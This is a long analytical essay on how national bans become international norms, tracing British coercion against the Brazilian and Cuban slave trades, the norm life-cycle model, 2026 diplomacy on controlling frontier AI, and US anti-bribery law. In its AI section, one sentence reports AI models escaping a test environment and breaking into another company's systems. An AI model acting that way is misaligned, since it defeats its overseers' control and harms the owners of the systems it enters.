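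The United States finally agreed to mutual search in 1862, a year after the Civil War began. British arguments had changed little since 1841, but most of the slave states had left the Union, so the people with the strongest reasons to reject those arguments were no longer in Congress.

### Seizing ships without consent

Portugal and Brazil were weaker, and after some years of failed negotiation Britain acted without their agreement. At the end of the 1830s Palmerston authorised the navy to seize Portuguese ships that were carrying slaves or were equipped to carry them. Because no treaty covered these seizures, the officers who made them could be sued, and Palmerston had to ask Parliament to protect them.

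The Lords at first rejected his bill. The Duke of Wellington, a former prime minister, cited the *Le Louis* judgment against peacetime searches and warned that the policy risked "universal war" by provoking other maritime nations. Parliament passed the measure in 1839, which let the navy seize Portuguese slavers south of the equator as well as north of it and take them to British courts.

Joseph Denman was among the officers who used the new approach. In 1840 he blockaded Gallinas, a notorious slaving station in West Africa. He captured fifteen ships there, freed 800 people, and destroyed eight barracoons, the sheds in which dealers held captives before loading them. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* reports that the trade to Brazil fell considerably between mid-1839 and mid-1842. In 1842 Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain.

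The Brazilian trade soon recovered, partly because in May 1842 the British government's law officers withdrew their support for actions like Denman's, and one of the Gallinas dealers sued him for destroying property. Denman won, but the case took six years, and in the meantime other naval officers had good reason to be cautious. Lord Aberdeen, the new foreign secretary, wrote that "a good, however eminent, should not be attained otherwise than by lawful means".

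Within three years Aberdeen was responsible for a measure much like Palmerston's. Britain's right to search Brazilian ships came from the Portuguese treaty of 1817. In 1845 that right was about to expire, and Brazil would not renew it. Aberdeen turned to the treaty of 1826, in which Brazil had agreed to treat slave trading by its subjects as piracy, and argued that any state could punish pirates. He expected the law officers to provide "such an opinion as we desire".

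Some MPs objected that Brazil had never made slave trading piracy in its own law. Peel replied that Brazil did not need to, because it had accepted the principle by treaty. Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, and the law officers then indicated that they were not confident it was valid. *The aftermath of the Aberdeen Act* (2010) describes Aberdeen as more concerned than Palmerston with "at least the façade of legality".

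The act allowed Britain to seize Brazilian slavers and try them in British courts. It did not stop the trade, which grew again in the late 1840s as Britain cut its duties on slave-grown sugar.

### Brazil in 1850

In 1849 Palmerston, back at the Foreign Office, moved the effort closer to the Brazilian coast. The end of a blockade at Buenos Aires had freed some ships, and a well-placed informant in Brazil was sending regular, accurate intelligence. By June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian harbours and sending parties ashore. At Paranaguá, in the south, a warship exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort.

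On 8 July most of the Chamber of Deputies supported strong resistance. Three days later the emperor, Pedro II, chaired a full meeting of the Council of State, and the government began to prepare to abolish the trade. A new law followed in September. By the end of the year the trade had fallen sharply, and by 1853 it had practically stopped.

According to Needell's summary in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* (2002), Leslie Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure had ended the trade. *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)* similarly finds British naval incursions "largely responsible" for persuading Brazil to pass a new law against the trade and, for the first time, to enforce one. The dates strongly support this, since Brazil had left its own ban unenforced for nineteen years and changed course within weeks of the navy's arrival in its ports. The foreign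 minister, Paulino José Soares de Sousa, told the deputies that the country had little choice.

The emperor seems to have remembered it the same way. In January 1864 he urged his new prime minister to think about the future of slavery, so that "what occurred in respect to the slave trade does not happen again". He proposed freeing children born to slave mothers after a certain date. Like the Danish ministers of 1792, he wanted to act before a stronger power forced him to.

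*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* disputes accounts that treat Brazil as a passive target of the British navy. It criticises the historian Niall Ferguson for writing as if Britain had obtained a Brazilian law against the slave trade simply by sending a gunboat. Brazil already had such a law, and by 1850 its central government had become strong enough to enforce one. The provincial violence of the 1830s had subsided, and the government had regained much of the power it had given away.

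Politics in Brazil had also changed. Many planters had fallen into debt to the slave traders, who were mostly Portuguese, and Paulino could tell them that the traders took most of the profit. The Conservatives in office had close ties to the planters and merchants and publicly defended slavery, so they had a better chance than the Liberals of getting the planters to accept abolition. Needell thinks that British pressure on a Liberal government in 1850 would have led to protest, armed intervention and political chaos. In his view, the Conservatives gave up long-term access to slave labour to preserve their state.

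This account is persuasive about why the law worked, but less so about why the government passed it. The Conservatives could have used a functioning state to keep protecting the trade, as they did until the warships came. However, force in the early 1840s had produced only a temporary fall in the trade. The comparison is imperfect, since the earlier actions were mostly on the African coast and the later ones were in Brazilian ports. Still, it seems unlikely that either British naval force or Brazilian administration could have achieved the result alone.

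Graden gives more credit to enslaved people. In January 1835, about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, fought soldiers and police for three hours in Salvador, the capital of Bahia. Soon afterwards, a Rio newspaper quoted the provincial president's warning that "every slave disembarked on our beaches is a fresh barrel of gunpowder". That May, the provincial assembly asked the national parliament to stop the slave trade. In 1848, police in the far south uncovered a conspiracy they believed involved 1,500 slaves.

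Needell questions how frightened planters were, since they bought more Africans in the years after the revolt than in any comparable period. Graden answers that planters needed workers and put immediate profit ahead of a possible disaster. This explains why fear did not end the trade in 1835, but it also means that something else must have changed by 1850.

British action may have made slave revolt harder to ignore, because it was no longer just a general danger of slavery but something that might break out during a British blockade. Graden finds that the squadron's appearance off Brazil encouraged slaves and freed people to resist. When the Council of State considered a war with Britain, it named a slave revolt among the likely consequences, along with paralysed commerce, lost revenue and weakness in a coming conflict with Argentina.

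Some historians have looked for causes outside Britain and Brazil. *British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* links the end of the trade to the growth of the world economy, in which each newly connected commodity market created different problems for slaveholders and their opponents. Others have suggested that fear of yellow fever turned Brazilians against slave ships. After reviewing the evidence, Needell questions both the yellow fever explanation and the one based on revolt.

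Britain could easily have failed. The same year, the Commons rejected William Hutt's motion to end the treaties and African patrols by 232 votes to 154, after Palmerston and the prime minister threatened to resign. Hutt would have won if 40 members had changed sides. The fight at Paranaguá had alarmed British naval officers, and the legal basis for the raids was doubtful. If Brazil had held out for a year or two, Britain might have had to stop. The outcome therefore depended partly on Brazilian ministers overestimating British resolve, or at least being unwilling to test it.

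Brazil's enforcement of the ban lasted. Portuguese and Brazilian ships took fewer than 10,000 people from Africa after 1850, and the authorities suppressed the last attempts at smuggling in the mid-1850s. But British pressure never fully ended during these years. The Aberdeen Act remained in force, and a British blockade of Rio in the winter of 1862–63, which London later repudiated, reminded Brazilians of what Britain could do. By the time the pressure eased, Brazil had found other ways to supply its plantations with labor. Coffee planters bought 5,000 to 6,000 slaves a year from other provinces, and slavery survived until 1888.

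### Cuba

After Brazil closed its ports, Cuba was almost the only large market left. Spanish carriers took another 215,824 people from Africa between 1851 and 1866.

Britain had earlier tried a different kind of pressure in Cuba. In 1840 it appointed David Turnbull, a committed abolitionist, as consul-general in Havana to press the authorities to register existing slaves. Inspectors could then have identified and freed new arrivals on the plantations, not just at sea. Kaufmann and Pape call the effort a disaster. Slaves rebelled in 1844, the authorities responded with harsh measures against free black people, and an 1845 law prohibited searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves.

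Britain also found it hard to use force against the Cuban slave trade. Spain, which ruled Cuba, was weak, as Brazil was, but the United States wanted the island for itself. When British warships began applying slave-trade warrants in Cuban waters in 1858, the United States reacted with such hostility that the British government feared it might seize Cuba, and withdrew the ships. American rivalry with Britain protected the Cuban trade for several more years.

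Cuba banned further imports in 1867, and Kaufmann and Pape count this as a result of British coercion. Judging by the order of events, the United States deserves at least some of the credit. The treaty of 1862 stopped slavers from using the American flag, and the defeat of the South in 1865 ended the political power of the slaveholders who had wanted to acquire Cuba. Britain had been pressing Spain to end the trade since 1814, but did not succeed until five years after the United States stopped obstructing its efforts.

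### Did others believe Britain?

French and American critics thought the patrols were a cover for British control of ocean trade. Kaufmann and Pape find little to support this. The naval bases Britain acquired in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important sea routes and had almost no use except against slavers.

The suspicion was better founded on land. Britain intervened at Lagos in 1851 to install a more co-operative ruler, intervened again in 1853, and annexed Lagos in 1861. Burroughs cites research by Robin Law suggesting that anti-slavery treaties with African rulers prepared the way for colonial expansion, because they accustomed Britain to disregarding those rulers' sovereignty. This expansion confirmed what foreigners expected, whether or not anyone in London had planned it in 1807.

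British diplomats also made the suspicion more plausible by combining moral and commercial demands in the same negotiations. A treaty with Portugal in 1810 restricted the Portuguese slave trade and also fixed import duties on British goods entering Brazil. In 1826 Britain would recognise Brazil's independence only if Brazil banned the slave trade and granted commercial privileges that Britain did not offer in return. Brazilians resented the privileges, and a Brazilian merchant could easily conclude that the two demands served the same purpose.

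Britons' private business with slavery also gave Brazilian deputies grounds to call the British hypocrites. *After 1833* (Mulhern, 2018) examines British slaveholding in Brazil, in mining and beyond it, after Parliament had voted to free slaves in the colonies. It also studies how British merchant credit and banking were linked to Brazilian slavery. After 1846, British consumers were buying Brazilian sugar too.

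The competitive motive therefore did some damage abroad even though it had little influence on British policy. The French and Americans accused Britain of seeking command of the sea and said little about West Indian planters. A rival with the world's largest navy was asking for the right to stop their ships, which was enough to make them suspicious without evidence that sugar interests controlled Parliament.

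Yet a purer British policy probably wouldn't have satisfied French critics. By 1841 Britain had given up its own slave trade and freed its own slaves, both at great expense, but that was when French hostility reached its height. If costly restraint proves good faith, Britain had offered about as much proof as any state could, and French newspapers still explained its restraint in another way. Their readers judged the patrols by their opinion of Britain, which depended on the dispute over Syria as well as on slavery.

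Britain's own abolition did help in some ways. If British ships had still been carrying more captives than any other country's, Britain could hardly have proposed that states search each other's ships, because its own merchants would have been among the first to lose by it. The Danish government took abolition seriously in 1792 because it thought Britain would abolish its own trade. When Paulino defended the end of the trade in 1850, he told the deputies that Brazil was isolated, that the rest of the civilised world now opposed the trade, and that Brazil could not "resist the torrent". He could not have said this if Britain had still been trading slaves.

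These arguments worked best on governments that had another reason to accept them. Denmark's trade was small, and Paulino spoke while British warships were on the coast. France and the United States had heard the same moral case for decades and acted on their own timetables.

Freeing its own slaves may have done more to strengthen Britain as an adversary than as an example. In 1845 several French newspapers warned that in a war the British would stir up slave revolts in France's colonies. Before 1833 such a plan would also have endangered Jamaica and Barbados, but once slavery had ended there, Britain could threaten other countries' plantations without the same risk to its own. In the mid-1840s, when appeals to the British example had become a liability, French abolitionists used this fear to argue that France should free its slaves before Britain could incite them.

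## How a national rule becomes an international norm

In 1850 Paulino told Brazil's deputies that their country could not resist the torrent. He meant that other governments now expected Brazil to give up the slave trade and would think badly of it if it refused. Political scientists call such an expectation a norm. Their best-known account of how norms spread bears on the last link in the chain, in which states adopt a limit that began elsewhere, though nobody pressed them to.

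*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. "Appropriate" is meant morally. Pricing oil in dollars is a common practice but not a norm, because nobody thinks it immoral for a country to use another currency. Many international norms began as domestic ones. For example, campaigners in a handful of countries first demanded women's suffrage, and governments elsewhere later granted it without much of a campaign at home.

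### The life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the spread of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, and argue that different people, motives and methods matter at each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Campaigners and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism, belief in the cause | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise and censure, backed by rewards and sanctions |
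| Internalisation | Professions and officials | The behaviour has come to seem natural | Training, repetition, habit |

Norms emerge because particular people promote them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Much of this work is choosing how to describe the problem. The term "female circumcision" linked the practice to male circumcision, which many societies value, and campaigners against it made little headway until they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

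Campaigners also need an organisation to work from, and in most cases states must write the norm into specific international rules before it can spread widely. Written rules define what counts as a violation and how to punish it. There are exceptions, such as women's suffrage, which spread quickly in regions that had no such rules.

In a cascade, governments adopt the norm even where few of their own citizens demand it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that they do so partly for legitimacy, because citizens judge a government by what other countries say about it. Governments also want to show that they belong to the group, and leaders want to think well of themselves. Once a norm is internalised, governments follow it without these motives. Hardly anyone now debates whether slavery is useful, for example, and a government that kept to the norm against it would not think it had made a choice.

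### Tipping points and critical states

A norm reaches a tipping point between emergence and cascade, after which adoption speeds up. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win the vote in twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed then. About 48 more states followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. Sixty states, again about a third, supported it by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 supporting the Ottawa treaty that December.

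From such cases they estimate that a norm rarely tips before a third of states have adopted it. They call this a tentative hypothesis and say that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when it will happen.

Which states adopt a norm also matters. A landmine ban could achieve its purpose without a country that had never made or used mines, so such a country was not a critical state. France and Britain both made mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped start the cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink add that moral standing can also make a state critical, citing South Africa under Nelson Mandela.

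A norm can spread without every critical state joining. The United States refused to sign the landmine treaty, and the norm spread anyway. American officials kept explaining why they needed mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that the norm had influenced even them. The officials would have had no need to explain if nobody objected to landmines.

### Whether the slave trade fits

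In 1990 the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann described the ban on the slave trade as an early case of a "global prohibition regime", a set of norms under which states everywhere make an activity a crime. His central figures are "transnational moral entrepreneurs", who persuade people that something ordinary is evil and then demand that every state suppress it. Finnemore and Sikkink use his phrase "moral proselytism" for this work. Nadelmann expected governments to use diplomatic pressure, payments and even military force as well, so Britain's methods are consistent with his account.

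Kaufmann and Pape disagree with this picture on the narrower point of who changed British policy. They find that foreign networks had hardly any effect on it, since the Dissenters behind it mainly wanted to reform their own country. The campaigners were certainly moral entrepreneurs, but the decisive part of their work was in Britain.

The cascade is harder to find. If we count the Vienna declaration and the early promises to stop the slave trade, the tipping point came around 1820, but the trade hardly shrank until 1850.

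Finnemore and Sikkink could reply that their cascade allows for pressure, since they say that material sanctions and incentives reinforce diplomatic praise and censure. But when British warships burned ships in Brazilian harbours, force did much more than reinforce diplomacy. If a cascade includes every case in which states give way one after another, for whatever reason, the term explains very little. A more useful test is whether states with no reason to fear punishment joined.

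Tuscany, Haiti and the Hanseatic cities accepted search treaties on easy terms, but none of them had much of a slave trade to lose. The critical states in the 1840s were Brazil and Spain, and the example of the others moved neither. Britain forced Brazil to act, and the trade to Spanish Cuba outlasted Brazil's by more than a decade. Condemnation of the trade spread in something like a cascade, starting with the states to which the trade mattered least.

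That condemnation still had some value to Britain. It gave Paulino a respectable reason for a retreat he had to make anyway, and it may help explain why Brazil did not return to the trade after the warships left. The slave trade fits the beginning and end of the life cycle fairly well. In the model's middle stage, states join because others have, but in this case the most important ones joined because of force.

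### Resistance, reinterpretation and reversal

Later scholars have objected that the model makes norms seem to spread more smoothly than they do. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, review 30 years of this research. They criticize the model for showing norm entrepreneurs only at the start of the life cycle and only as outsiders trying to influence governments, although a state can be an entrepreneur itself. Britain after 1815 is an example, with a Slave Trade Department in its Foreign Office.

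Finnemore and Sikkink's model also largely leaves out organised opponents. In it, a state outside the norm is mostly one that has not joined yet. Orchard and Wiener describe Alan Bloomfield's work on "antipreneurs", who defend the status quo by rebutting each new claim and preventing precedents from accumulating. His example is Russia's resistance to the Responsibility to Protect, the doctrine that other states may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Norm saboteurs undermine norms that already exist. Andrea Schneiker applied the term to the first Trump administration's treatment of bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

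Other critics doubt that a norm means the same thing to everyone who accepts it. When Myanmar's government obstructed foreign aid after a cyclone in 2008, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed using the Responsibility to Protect to deliver aid without the government's consent. Most governments rejected the idea, and the United Nations adviser on the doctrine called it a misapplication. Kouchner seems to have sincerely believed his interpretation, because France had thought of human protection this broadly since the 1980s. Britain and Brazil similarly disagreed about what Brazil had accepted in 1826 when it agreed to treat slave trading as piracy.

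A state can also adopt a norm without carrying it out. Orchard and Wiener stress that a norm can change or weaken as legislatures, courts and officials put it into practice. Brazil's 1831 law "for the English to see" is a clear example.

States can also abandon a norm, as France did when it restored slavery in 1802. The landmine treaty, which supplied much of the evidence for the life cycle, has also started to lose members. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all near Russia, moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and the ban now limited their defences.

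Finnemore and Sikkink foresaw part of this criticism. They wrote that many norms never reach a tipping point, that a norm may not complete the life cycle, and that every new norm must compete with older ones. They also distinguish a norm's existence from states' behavior, so a violation does not show that the norm has disappeared. Orchard and Wiener themselves think disputes over a norm can be healthy. Wiener has written that "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm", because people who have been able to dispute a rule are more likely to regard it as legitimate.

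These replies have some force, but if both obedience and disobedience with an excuse count as evidence of a norm, almost nothing could show that a norm is absent. It is sensible to specify beforehand what evidence would show this. If a state openly breaks the supposed norm, offers no excuse and suffers no loss of standing, that is good evidence that the norm doesn't exist.

The way scholars chose their cases is a more serious problem. The one-third estimate comes from norms that did cascade, so it doesn't show how many others reached a third of states and stopped there. Suppose that ten norms had reached that level and only two had gone on to cascade. Both would fit the estimate, but a campaigner who relied on it to predict a cascade would be wrong in eight of the ten cases.

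Finnemore and Sikkink give the campaign against alcohol as an example of failure. Many of its supporters also campaigned against slavery and for women's votes, but it never reached a tipping point internationally. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument by Sikkink and Margaret Keck that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short, or when they promise legal equality. Drinking did not fit this pattern until people learned of its effects on unborn children. The argument is plausible, but other scholars dispute it. Richard Price pointed out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many others, yet only they have attracted such a prohibition. The slave trade is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because it plainly caused bodily harm, yet Brazil's planters had heard the moral case against it for decades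 without being persuaded.

### What governments said about AI in 2026

Governments issued statements about AI through much of 2026, many of them about the risk that people would lose control of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) covers the meetings of June and July. At the June summit in Évian, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies, and their declarations dealt more with children's safety than with frontier AI. In July the UN brought all 193 of its members to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

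On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal. The appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the names of leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

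The next day Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said he would not stifle AI, which he called bigger than the industrial revolution, and that his Department of Justice would keep watch on it. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had called for regulation shortly before. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a multilateral framework for managing the risks. He recalled that even Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a shared threat to their existence, according to a Korean news report, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026).

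Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger controls, but he also said that nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open frontier model together. A state that fears falling behind has a motive to compete, and in this case that motive led to a plan to catch up with the leaders in AI rather than restrain them.

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

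Macron gathered some of the same people in November for a declaration that nine states and nine companies signed. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models and early warning of serious incidents. The developers among them also promise mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it too weak. The American treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

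| Month in 2026 | Statement or agreement | States | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Joint statement at the Pax Silica summit, Washington | 35 | A pro-growth approach to AI |
| July | Agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | 29 | A Chinese-led body for cooperation on AI |
| September | Finnish and Norwegian call | 20 | Testing, incident reports, a possible international institution |
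| November | Paris declaration | 9 | Common evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, early warnings |

Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, drew more signatures at its summit than either of the statements about controlling frontier AI. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands supported both approaches, joining Pax Silica in June and signing the Finnish and Norwegian call three months later. Signing any of these documents evidently commits a government to very little, as was true of the Vienna declaration in 1815.

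### The campaign to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners outside government want much more than diplomats have offered. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges states to act without waiting for another warning. His organisation, ControlAI, works largely through lawmakers. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Even a large group of legislators cannot conclude a treaty, but they can raise questions that ministers would prefer to avoid, which is how Wilberforce's thirty or so reliable votes became useful.

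In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) gave the Future of Life Institute's response to the UN meetings. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers immediately and to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. He also wants countries to keep companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of their markets. His proposals are close to the claim about restraint, because a country that adopted them all would be limiting its own developers and putting pressure on foreign ones. But Aguirre argues from the need to protect citizens, and his case for excluding an unsafe foreign company would be just as strong in a country with no AI developers to restrain.

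The campaign's wording is also disputed. Miotti and Aguirre use "superintelligence" to name a danger. In the same speech in which he rejected international control, Trump proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as a compliment to the technology. Campaigners against genital mutilation succeeded by choosing a word that their opponents could not comfortably use, whereas Trump has adopted the AI campaigners' word before it has had much effect as a warning.

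### Why a count of states says so little

Twenty-four states, about one in eight UN members, have signed the September call or the Paris declaration, and five of them have signed both. The usual estimate puts the tipping point for a norm at a third of states, which would be 65, so this norm is well short of it.

The number of countries that restrict frontier AI matters less than how much computing power they have. Tanner and colleagues report a UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If every other country banned frontier AI, the ban would cover only about a tenth of that capacity. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the United States and China both stayed out of the September call.

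The landmine treaty could work without the United States because each government that gives up mines spares some people from injury, whatever the United States does in Korea. If the danger from AI depends on the least cautious developer, a world with only two careless states might be little safer than one where all 193 are careless. In that case, the United States and China are critical states in the strictest sense, because the norm would not work without both of them.

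A few other states may be critical because of what they supply. The Netherlands signed both statements, and its company ASML makes machines that are indispensable for producing the most advanced chips. Japan signed in Paris and also has an important chip-equipment industry. Neither statement mentions chips, but if these governments made their exports depend on how the buyer regulated AI, their signatures would matter far more than their share of computing power suggests.

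The 24 are also hard to count as early adopters because, in the life cycle, the states that lead a cascade have accepted the norm for themselves. If the norm is that a state should limit frontier AI, signing either document does not mean adopting it, since neither contains a cap or a pause. Most of the signatories also have no leading AI company that a cap would restrain, so they are asking for rules that would mainly burden Americans and Chinese. Their motive is mostly safety, which is reason enough to ask, but they cannot point to a sacrifice of their own, as Britain could after 1807.

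### The stage that AI limits have reached

On this evidence, a norm of limiting frontier AI is still emerging. Its committed campaigners can work through several forums, including the UN's scientific panel, the Geneva dialogue and Macron's Paris meetings, but they are still trying to persuade governments that the problem exists. No critical state has accepted a limit as part of such a norm.

The landmine case suggests a way to check whether a norm exists. American officials defended their mines in Korea as an exception, which showed that they recognised a rule. Trump made no such excuse in September. He compared people who worry about AI to people who had warned about global warming, and he presented the refusal to slow down as a policy to be proud of. If there were a norm against racing, he would have had to explain why America was racing. He did promise that the United States would lead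 in AI safely and responsibly, so there may be a weak norm that governments should at least say they care about safety.

The United States also does most of what Bloomfield expects of an antipreneur, an actor that resists a new norm. It disputes the danger, declines to sign documents that might set a precedent, and has recruited 34 other countries to a competing statement. Brazil had no such support for the slave trade in the 1840s. By then, few governments would defend the trade in public, even if they did little to stop it.

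The content of the proposed norm may also make it harder to spread. It is clear whether a soldier has laid a mine, but "human direction, oversight and control" of AI could describe nearly any arrangement that a government already has. The harm that worries campaigners most has not happened, and it would take a long and disputed series of steps to cause it. Recent events have made those steps a little less hypothetical. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and the September call refers to AI gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems.

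Nadelmann's work gives some reason to think a ban could be enforced if states agreed on one. He argued that prohibitions work worst against activities that need few resources and little skill, are easy to hide, and satisfy a demand that nothing else can meet. Training a frontier model takes scarce chips and rare expertise, so it should be easier to prohibit than drug smuggling. But research on algorithms is much easier to hide than training, and the demand for better AI shows no sign of weakening.

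Campaigners also have to contend with the speed of AI progress, although norms do seem to spread faster than they used to. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the norm against violence towards women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years, compared with about eighty for women's suffrage. The UN panel found that the software tasks AI agents can handle have been doubling in size roughly every four to seven months. If the slower rate continued for five years, the tasks would be about 380 times as large. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a session after that.

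## Four later domestic bans and what their makers sought abroad

Britain's campaign shows that a state can turn its own ban into a rule for others, but one case can't show which parts were peculiar to Britain. Since 1969 the United States has given up biological weapons, most CFC aerosols and foreign bribery before its main rivals did, and the European Union has put a price on carbon. The carbon price is a charge, not a ban, but it imposes a cost on European producers that many foreign competitors do not bear. The useful questions in each case are what the state gave up, who lost by it, what the state did abroad, how others responded, and whether the limit lasted.

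### Bribery

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. It grew out of the Watergate hearings, which revealed that large corporations had contributed illegally to Richard Nixon's election campaign. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, then offered amnesty to companies that disclosed questionable foreign payments, and more than 400 came forward. The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid out over $100 million, some of it to the prime minister of Japan.

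Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, finds that morality was one reason for the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act but not the main one in the congressional hearings. Senators feared that American companies' bribes abroad were discrediting capitalism and bringing down friendly governments during the Cold War. This gave Congress a reason to restrain those companies regardless of what German or British ones did. Some legislators also thought that a treaty would be easy to get, or that other states might copy the law unprompted, much as British abolitionists had expected in 1807.

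The ban hurt exporters, especially in aerospace, arms and large construction projects, where the customer is usually a government. Germany, Britain and other rich countries let their companies bribe foreign officials and deduct the bribes from their taxes. In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, more than 30 per cent of respondents with foreign business blamed the ban for sales lost by American companies. Companies that wanted a weaker law had a reason to give that answer, so the survey is better evidence of discontent than of losses.

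Some businesses pushed for repeal and failed. The political scientist Ellen Gutterman, whose explanation Brewster discusses, argues that they failed because no politician could risk voting to permit corruption. Brewster thinks this norm alone would not have saved the law, which she says survived because successive governments hardly enforced it. The Justice Department and the SEC together brought only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million.

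A government can keep a limit in law but neglect to enforce it, an option missing from the earlier model, which considered only enforcement and repeal. Doing so removes much of the competitive loss without the embarrassment of repeal. Anyone judging whether a state has restrained its AI developers would therefore have to look at inspections and penalties as well as the statute.

Weak enforcement did not satisfy everyone, because executives could still go to prison. General Electric, which had settled bribery charges, decided that doing business without bribes suited it and lobbied for a treaty through the International Chamber of Commerce. Boeing and Merck also wanted stricter rules at home and abroad. DeSombre found a similar change among American industries under conservation laws, but companies split over the bribery ban, and some kept asking for its repeal.

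The push for a treaty began before the act. In 1975, two years earlier, the Senate unanimously called for anti-bribery rules in trade negotiations. Exporters' complaints about the act kept the demand alive, but American diplomats made little progress for twenty years. Talks at the United Nations broke down over Cold War politics and over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In trade talks, other governments first replied that corruption was not a trade issue. Later they asked for better access to the American market in return. The United States refused, whereas Britain had been more willing to pay Portugal and Spain for their agreement.

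Opinion abroad changed in the 1990s for reasons that had little to do with American exporters. Economists had once seen bribes as a tolerable way around rigid bureaucracies, but new research showed that corruption seriously harmed poor countries. The World Bank, whose staff had watched projects fail in corrupt states, adopted rules against bribery after 1996. Corruption scandals in Germany, France and Britain made it awkward for their governments to oppose a treaty, although all three resisted at first for fear of losing contracts. Brewster attributes most of the change in thinking to causes other than the United States, whose contribution was to have negotiations already open at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, when opinion shifted.

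The OECD's members and five other states signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, which requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime. American enforcement then grew greatly, with 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, and seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies. The German company Siemens paid the most, $800 million. Brewster argues that the treaty made other governments accept such prosecutions and help with evidence, so American prosecutors could pursue bribery without putting their own exporters at a disadvantage. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, in *Policeman for the World*, similarly note that how much the law costs American companies depends on how far it also deters foreign ones.

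Congress passed the ban in 1977, but prosecutors began to enforce it vigorously only after rivals had promised to accept the same rule. That order of events fits poorly with the claim that restraint comes first and pressure follows.

### Whether American prosecutions changed other countries

Most of the other parties did very little after signing the convention. Only ten of the 33 original signatories besides the United States had completed a single case a decade after it took effect, and eight still had not after two decades (Acorn and Allen 2021, *Transnational Legal Spillover?*).

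Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, tested whether American prosecutors could get such countries to enforce their own laws. Using data for 1998–2008, they found that a country was about twenty times more likely to do so once the United States had prosecuted one of its companies. Germany and Britain fit the pattern. Germany completed its first case after American authorities had pursued Daimler, and Britain did so after they had pursued British Aerospace. Kaczmarek and Newman suggest that an American case alerts companies to the risk of punishment, helps local prosecutors get resources and gives opposition parties an issue to campaign on.

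Acorn and Allen repeated the test with official data on 29 countries up to 2018. An American prosecution still made a first domestic case more likely, but by a factor of about 4.5 instead of twenty. They also looked at later cases, because a country that prosecutes once and stops has hardly changed its policy. Hungary, for example, had completed more than two dozen actions, all from one investigation. Acorn and Allen found no clear effect for countries that had already enforced their law once.

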